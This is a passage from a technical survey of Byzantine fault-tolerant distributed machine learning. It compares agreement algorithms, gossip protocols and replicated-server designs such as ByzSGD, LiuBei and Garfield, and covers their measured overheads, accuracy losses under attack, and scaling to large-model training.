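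Cambus and colleagues propose a synchronous algorithm for n > 3f instead. In each coordinate, a machine trims the extreme values to get an interval. It also computes the geometric median of every group of n − f vectors and finds the box that contains these medians. Its new vector is the midpoint of the overlap between the intervals and the box. The printed proof that the range halves each round is incomplete, because it compares the midpoints of the trimmed intervals rather than those of the overlaps. The accuracy guarantee also weakens by a factor of 2√d, where d is the number of parameters. For the model with 1.76 million parameters in the ByzSGD experiments, that factor is about 2,650.

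Melnyk's algorithm keeps every output in the region spanned by the correct vectors and shrinks the smallest ball around them to 71% of its radius each round, compared with about 94% for the best earlier algorithm. However, Melnyk's algorithm needs more than (d + 1)f machines in a synchronous network and more than (d + 2)f in an asynchronous one, which rules it out for neural networks.

Milentijević and Schmid (2026), in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, avoid this dependence by letting outputs lie somewhat outside the smallest ball around the correct vectors. In a synchronous network, n > 3f is enough for the radius to shrink to at most 87% of its previous value each round, with outputs staying within 2.45 times the original radius of the ball's centre. An asynchronous network requires n > 4f, the radius shrinks to at most 97% each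 round, and outputs stay within 6.3 times the original radius.

To tolerate one Byzantine machine, the asynchronous version needs five machines, while MDA needs seven. But it may take 22 rounds to halve the radius, while MDA with seven machines halves the largest distance in four rounds. Unlike with MDA, adding machines also does not bring the guaranteed result arbitrarily close to the true average. This makes the method more attractive for keeping models close together than for averaging gradients from many machines.

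### Sparse networks

In all these algorithms, every machine communicates with every other. Gossip protocols reduce the traffic by having each machine exchange models only with its neighbours in a network, but the number of faults they can tolerate then depends on how the network is connected.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) expresses this through the algebraic connectivity μ₂ of the network that remains when all Byzantine machines are removed. μ₂ is an eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the links, and it is small if only a few links join two large parts of the network. Let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any correct machine has, with every link given weight 1. If 2b ≥ μ₂, no algorithm can work on every network with those values of b and μ₂, although one may work on some of them.

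The practical rule requires 4b < μ₂. Each machine computes the differences between its model and its neighbours' models, shortens the largest ones to the length of the 2b-th largest, and moves by a small multiple of their sum. If all machines are connected, μ₂ equals the number of correct machines, so the general limit is one third Byzantine machines, and the rule tolerates just under one fifth. For ten correct machines in a ring, μ₂ is only 0.38, so even one Byzantine neighbour exceeds the limit.

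Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack that pushes the two most weakly connected parts of the network in opposite directions, much as a Byzantine worker splits two servers. Their training guarantee, like the one for fully connected machines, still includes an error that depends on how much the local data differ.

A network can also change its links at random. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), each machine requests models from s randomly chosen others at every step. Because machines request models instead of accepting whatever arrives, a Byzantine machine cannot flood everyone. The number s has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of machines, but it is already large for 1,000 machines. With a tenth of the machines Byzantine, 1,000 steps and 99% certainty, the paper's formula gives s = 594 for 1,000 machines and 663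 for 10,000. Compared with contacting every machine, this saves a modest share of the communication at 1,000 machines and a large share at 10,000.

The paper's model allows almost half of the machines to be Byzantine, but the convergence proof covers far fewer. The proof requires an aggregation rule with an error factor κ below 1/6. If a share p of the received models may be false, every rule has a κ of at least p/(1 − 2p), so p must be below 1/8. El Mrini and colleagues report good results in experiments with up to 20% Byzantine machines.

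In *ROBY* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), another approach to serverless federated learning, the data owners maintain a shared dataset and benchmark models against it, which helps them agree on which ones to discard. A hospital with unusual patients would presumably have its model judged fairly only if the shared dataset included similar patients.

### Compared with separate servers

The main benefit of removing the separate server role is that there is no longer a small group of servers for an attacker to capture. If 23 machines are split into five ByzSGD servers and 18 workers, an attacker who captures two servers exceeds the limit on faulty servers while controlling less than a tenth of the machines. If all 23 machines have both roles, RB-TM tolerates any seven Byzantine machines and MDA tolerates any three.

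Without separate servers, every machine has to do a server's work, so the machines send more vectors. With 18 machines that have both roles, one exchange takes 18 · 17 = 306 vectors. If two of the machines may be Byzantine and the machines' data come from different distributions, the MDA algorithm's formulas give 19 exchanges at step 1,000, or 5,814 vectors. If the data come from one distribution, two exchanges are enough, or 612 vectors. By comparison, ByzSGD needs 180 vectors in an ordinary step with 18 workers and five separate servers.

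Removing the separate servers also reduces privacy, because each participant sends its gradients or models to all the others instead of to a few servers. Competing hospitals or banks may object to this more than to a shared server.

Finally, every machine needs enough memory and a fast enough connection. To run MDA in this example, each must hold 16 vectors at once, about 1.4 GB for ResNet-50. Machines in a data centre can easily do this, but for phones and small sensors this requirement may be a reason to keep separate servers.

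## What tolerance of faulty servers costs in practice

Counting vectors shows how much data a design sends, but not how much longer training takes. Researchers at EPFL measured training time in experiments with LiuBei, ByzSGD and the Garfield library between 2019 and 2021. Their CPU machines had two ten-core processors and two 10 Gbit/s network connections, and the usual task was classifying the small images in CIFAR-10.

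Reported overheads range from 0.1% to more than 1,100%, largely because the baselines differ. Some are relative to ordinary training on one trusted server. Others are relative to a server that tolerates only Byzantine workers, servers that tolerate only crashes, or another Byzantine-tolerant design.

### Time to reach a given accuracy

In their main tests, El-Mhamdi and colleagues used up to 20 workers and six servers to train a network with 1.76 million parameters. With mini-batches of 250 images and no attack, ordinary TensorFlow, averaging on one trusted server, reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds. The slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer, or roughly 350 seconds. ByzSGD tolerates faulty workers as well as faulty servers, so only part of the extra time comes from protecting against faulty servers.

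The overhead was larger with batches of 100. A smaller batch takes less time to compute but produces a gradient of the same size, so communication makes up more of each step.

The team also reported throughput, the number of model updates per second. By this measure, the overhead compared with ordinary TensorFlow was 24% to 176% for synchronous ByzSGD and 28% to 220% for asynchronous ByzSGD. An overhead of 220% means each update takes 3.2 times as long. The 32% figure is for one small network, while these ranges presumably cover networks of different sizes, since the tests included models from 0.3 MB to 239 MB. El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeated the percentages in the 2022 journal version.

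El Mhamdi and colleagues found that LiuBei took about 24% longer to train than ordinary TensorFlow, but had about 70% higher throughput than GuanYu, the first version of ByzSGD. They used 20 workers, with four servers for LiuBei and five for GuanYu. LiuBei usually needed two rounds of communication per step, compared with three for GuanYu.

The 2020 ByzSGD paper also gives a gain of up to 70%, but for synchronous over asynchronous ByzSGD. The asynchronous version should have been faster than GuanYu, because its servers exchanged models only once every 333 steps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had merged the LiuBei paper into this one, so the two figures may come from the same measurements and should not count as independent confirmation. The gain must also have varied a lot. On the network where synchronous ByzSGD had its 176% overhead, it could have been at most 16% faster than the asynchronous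 version, whose overhead never exceeded 220%.

In the asynchronous version, each machine waits for n − f replies, so preparing for fewer Byzantine machines means waiting for more replies and can make training slower. LiuBei's machines always wait for all the replies they request, so its speed did not depend on f_w or f_ps.

*Garfield* reports a similar test with MDA, in which ordinary TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 364 seconds, about 15% faster than a version with crash-tolerant servers. The Byzantine-tolerant version took 23% longer than the crash-tolerant one. These figures imply an overhead of 40% to 45% compared with ordinary TensorFlow, somewhat more than ByzSGD's 32%.

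### With one server, several or none

*Garfield* (2021) found that tolerating Byzantine servers adds more overhead than tolerating Byzantine workers. It separated the two overheads by running three designs in the same library: one trusted server with a robust aggregation rule, replicated servers, and machines without separate servers.

The standard TensorFlow set-up had 18 workers and six servers, and the PyTorch set-up had ten workers and three servers. Both were configured to tolerate up to three Byzantine workers and one Byzantine server, but every machine behaved correctly in the speed tests. The table shows the extra time per update compared with ordinary TensorFlow, for networks of different sizes.

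| Design | On CPUs | On GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server, Byzantine workers | 69–492% | 5–219% |
| Replicated servers that may only crash | 83–537% | 7–286% |
| Replicated servers, Byzantine servers and workers | 88–544% | 14–292% |
| No separate servers | 161–1,135% | 24–429% |

For replicated servers, the team counted the fastest correct server's updates, so the other servers may have been slower. The CPU tests also used more machines than the GPU tests, which explains part of the difference between columns.

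Even the design with one trusted server, which has no replicas, took up to 5.9 times as long per update as ordinary TensorFlow. This is partly because Garfield replaces TensorFlow's communication system with one that has to convert vectors before sending them, and the team found that these conversions took a noticeable amount of time. In PyTorch, ordinary training adds up gradients as they arrive, while Garfield collects them all before applying a robust rule. The percentages in the table therefore reflect this library as well as the algorithms.

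Comparing two designs within the library gives a better estimate of the overhead of not trusting the server. *Garfield* puts this overhead at 53% in its introduction, relative to tolerating only Byzantine workers, but does not name the network it measured. The figure may be a worst case, because the 22% given beside it for the comparison with crash tolerance is the top of a range. At the two ends of the ranges in the table, the replicated design is only 9% to 23% slower than the one with a trusted server. In a separate test on CPUs, preparing for one Byzantine server added 33% overhead.

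### Compared with servers that may only crash

A server that can only crash may stop, but it never sends false values. *Garfield* includes a crash-tolerant design for comparison, in which every worker sends its gradient to all the servers, and each server averages the gradients it receives. The workers download the model from one server, the primary. If the primary does not answer in time, they use the next server, whose model may lack a few recent updates. Training can continue as long as one server survives, so f_ps + 1 servers are enough to tolerate f_ps crashes.

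The replicated Byzantine-tolerant design was 1% to 42% slower than the crash-tolerant one on CPUs, and 0.1% to 22% slower on GPUs. The paper's text gives these figures for the design with one trusted server, but that must be a misprint, because that design was always faster than the crash-tolerant one.

The number of vectors each server receives may explain why the difference is modest. With 18 workers and six servers, a crash-tolerant server receives up to 18 gradients per step. A Byzantine-tolerant server receives the same gradients plus up to five models from other servers, which is 28% more vectors.

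Much of the overhead of tolerating Byzantine servers therefore comes from keeping several up-to-date copies of the model, which adds overhead whatever fault the copies guard against. Live replicas add more overhead than crash tolerance requires. An operator who fears only crashes can save the model to disk from time to time and, after a failure, repeat the steps since the last save. Saving adds little overhead to an ordinary step. For an operator who now relies on saved copies, switching to Byzantine tolerance adds the overhead of the replicas as well as the extra 1% to 42%.

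### Communication costs more than aggregation

*Garfield* also breaks down the time spent training ResNet-50 on CPUs. Computation took about 1.6 seconds per step in every design. Communication made up 75% to 86% of the overhead, and robust aggregation less than 11%.

In this test, communication took 22% longer with replicated servers that may only crash than with one trusted server using a robust rule, and 42% longer with replicated servers that may be Byzantine. Crash tolerance alone would thus have required about half of the additional communication time. The largest slowdowns relative to crash tolerance are also 22% (on GPUs) and 42% (on CPUs), but they measure something different.

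Aggregation is fast because it involves only simple arithmetic on vectors that have already arrived. On a GPU, averaging up to about 15 vectors with 10 million coordinates each took roughly 8 milliseconds, and the median took slightly longer. MDA's time grew with the square of the number of vectors in these tests, which used too few vectors and faults for its exponential growth to show.

This also explains why f_w and f_ps had such different effects on speed. Raising f_w did not add workers, so the amount of communication stayed the same and throughput hardly changed. Each increase in f_ps required three more servers, and throughput fell, though by less than half over the range tested. The number of steps needed for training did not change.

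The design without separate servers scaled worst. Its communication time grew with the square of the number of machines, compared with linear growth in ordinary training. Adding machines did not make the system process data faster.

### Accuracy lost without an attack

Tolerating faulty servers can also reduce accuracy. Even without an attack, ByzSGD and LiuBei ended with about 5% lower accuracy than ordinary training. The drop was larger with small batches, as expected from the noise condition. In the *Garfield* tests, ResNet-50 lost up to 10% in accuracy, although the smaller 1.76-million-parameter network lost almost none.

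More training time may not recover this accuracy, because a robust aggregation rule brings the model only near a minimum. Crash-tolerant training lost no accuracy, so replication alone does not explain the loss. *Garfield* attributes it to robust aggregation of the gradients and, in some designs, to differences between the servers' models. The loss was largest in the asynchronous design without separate servers, where machines may also combine outdated gradients and models.

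The same team measured how far apart the models on correct servers were late in training, at five points between steps 1,340 and 1,480. The largest distance between two models was between 1.3 and 1.5, with no clear downward trend. The theory predicts that this distance goes to zero as the learning rate does, but 140 steps are too few to test that.

The two largest differences between models also pointed in almost the same direction, about 7 to 11 degrees apart. This could happen if the models on one server or a group of servers differed from the rest. The earlier example with servers in two data centres shows why the median can have trouble removing such a division.

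### What happened under attack

ByzSGD, like LiuBei, withstood the four simple attacks described earlier, in which a single server was Byzantine. The two papers share much of their material, so these are probably not independent tests either.

Byzantine workers did far more damage. In the test described at the start, eight of 20 workers using the "a little is enough" attack cut accuracy from 67% to about 40%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used the strongest version of the attack in each set-up and also tried it with two of 18 workers, three of 21 and four of 20.

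This loss is much larger than the 5% lost without an attack. More servers would not have prevented it, because the gradients were too noisy for MDA. An operator with a limited budget might therefore gain more from larger batches than from extra servers, unless an attack on the servers is a serious possibility.

*Garfield* tested training with 11 workers and three servers, where one worker and one server were Byzantine. The two faulty machines sent either random vectors or correct vectors multiplied by −100. Ordinary and crash-tolerant training failed to learn anything useful, while the replicated Byzantine-tolerant design reached normal accuracy within 20 passes over the training data.

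A robust rule can easily reject such extreme vectors, and the two faulty machines did not coordinate. A harder test would use the feedback loop described earlier, in which both machines equivocate. With only three servers, this attack might have kept the two correct models apart.

None of the experiments included more than one attacking server, but several can move the median further than one can. If the correct models are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, adding one false value of 100 moves the median from 2 to 2.5, while adding three moves it to 3.5.

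In the ten-server run mentioned earlier, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prepared for three Byzantine servers but did not simulate an attack. Preparing for more Byzantine servers increased training time only slightly. This is consistent with the fall in throughput with Garfield, because the number of machines stayed at ten for every value of f_ps.

The experiments also did not test an adversary that adapts its models to LiuBei's filters or delays messages between correct machines. Garfield already includes machines that can carry out "a little is enough" and the attack from *Fall of Empires*, but its developers would have had to add a strategy that coordinates servers with workers.

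### Larger models without a parameter server

The largest network in these experiments was VGG, with 129 million parameters (491 MB). A language model with 32 billion parameters has about 250 times as many, and at four bytes per parameter, each of its gradients is 128 GB. A server that collected one gradient from each of 18 workers over a single 10 Gbit/s connection would need about 31 minutes per step, compared with 7 seconds for VGG. Connections in today's AI data centres are much faster, but a replicated server would still need enough memory to combine vectors of this size.

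In the *Garfield* tests, the percentage overhead stopped rising once models reached a certain size. Beyond that size, communication dominated, and it grew in proportion to the number of parameters in every design, including ordinary training. The same percentages might therefore apply to much larger models if the machines communicated in the same way. However, large training runs commonly have no parameter server, so their machines often communicate differently.

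A common alternative is all-reduce, in which the machines share the aggregation. With 64 machines, each one collects a sixty-fourth of every gradient, averages these pieces and sends the result to the others. Each machine sends about twice the size of a full gradient per step, however many machines take part. But every machine acts as the server for part of the model. If the model has 32 billion parameters, a single Byzantine machine of the 64 could choose the updates for 500 million of them.

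Replacing the average with the coordinate-wise median would protect against false gradients without increasing the traffic, since the median treats each coordinate separately, but a faulty machine computing the median could still send a false result. One solution would be to assign each piece to 3f + 1 machines, which agree on hashes of their inputs as described earlier. With f = 1, each machine would send four vectors' worth of gradients instead of one, and still send one vector's worth of results if recipients used hashes to check them. The total would be five vectors instead of two, or 2.5 times the traffic. With f = 3, the traffic would be 5.5 times the original amount.

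Large runs can also reduce traffic by having machines take many local steps between exchanges, or by compressing what they send. Less frequent exchanges would reduce the relative overhead of replication, because the extra messages would be spread over more computation. Garfield sends uncompressed vectors, so its results do not show how compression would affect a robust rule. Compression can add errors to correct gradients, so the rule could tolerate less noise from other sources. Repeating the measurements on current hardware would probably require some work on the code, since EPFL's Center for Digital Trust lists its support for *Garfield* as retired.

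Some large training runs use unvetted machines, but their checks focus on the workers. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Untrusted machines generated the model's practice answers, and a method called TOPLOC verified that they had run the model correctly. Separate training machines used the answers to update the model and sent out the new weights. TOPLOC did not verify those updates, so it protected against faulty workers but not against a faulty server.

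Gauntlet, another system from 2025, let anyone help train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It estimates how much each contributor's update lowers the loss. This helps exclude harmful updates, but it does not by itself protect against a machine that reports false scores.

Some recent systems, such as DIST-FL and DFL-C, tolerate a faulty aggregator, but on a much smaller scale. The DIST-FL speed tests used a 13.1 MB model, and a 128 GB model is nearly 10,000 times as large. Even if the replicas agreed only on hashes, each would still have to receive and combine full 128 GB updates.
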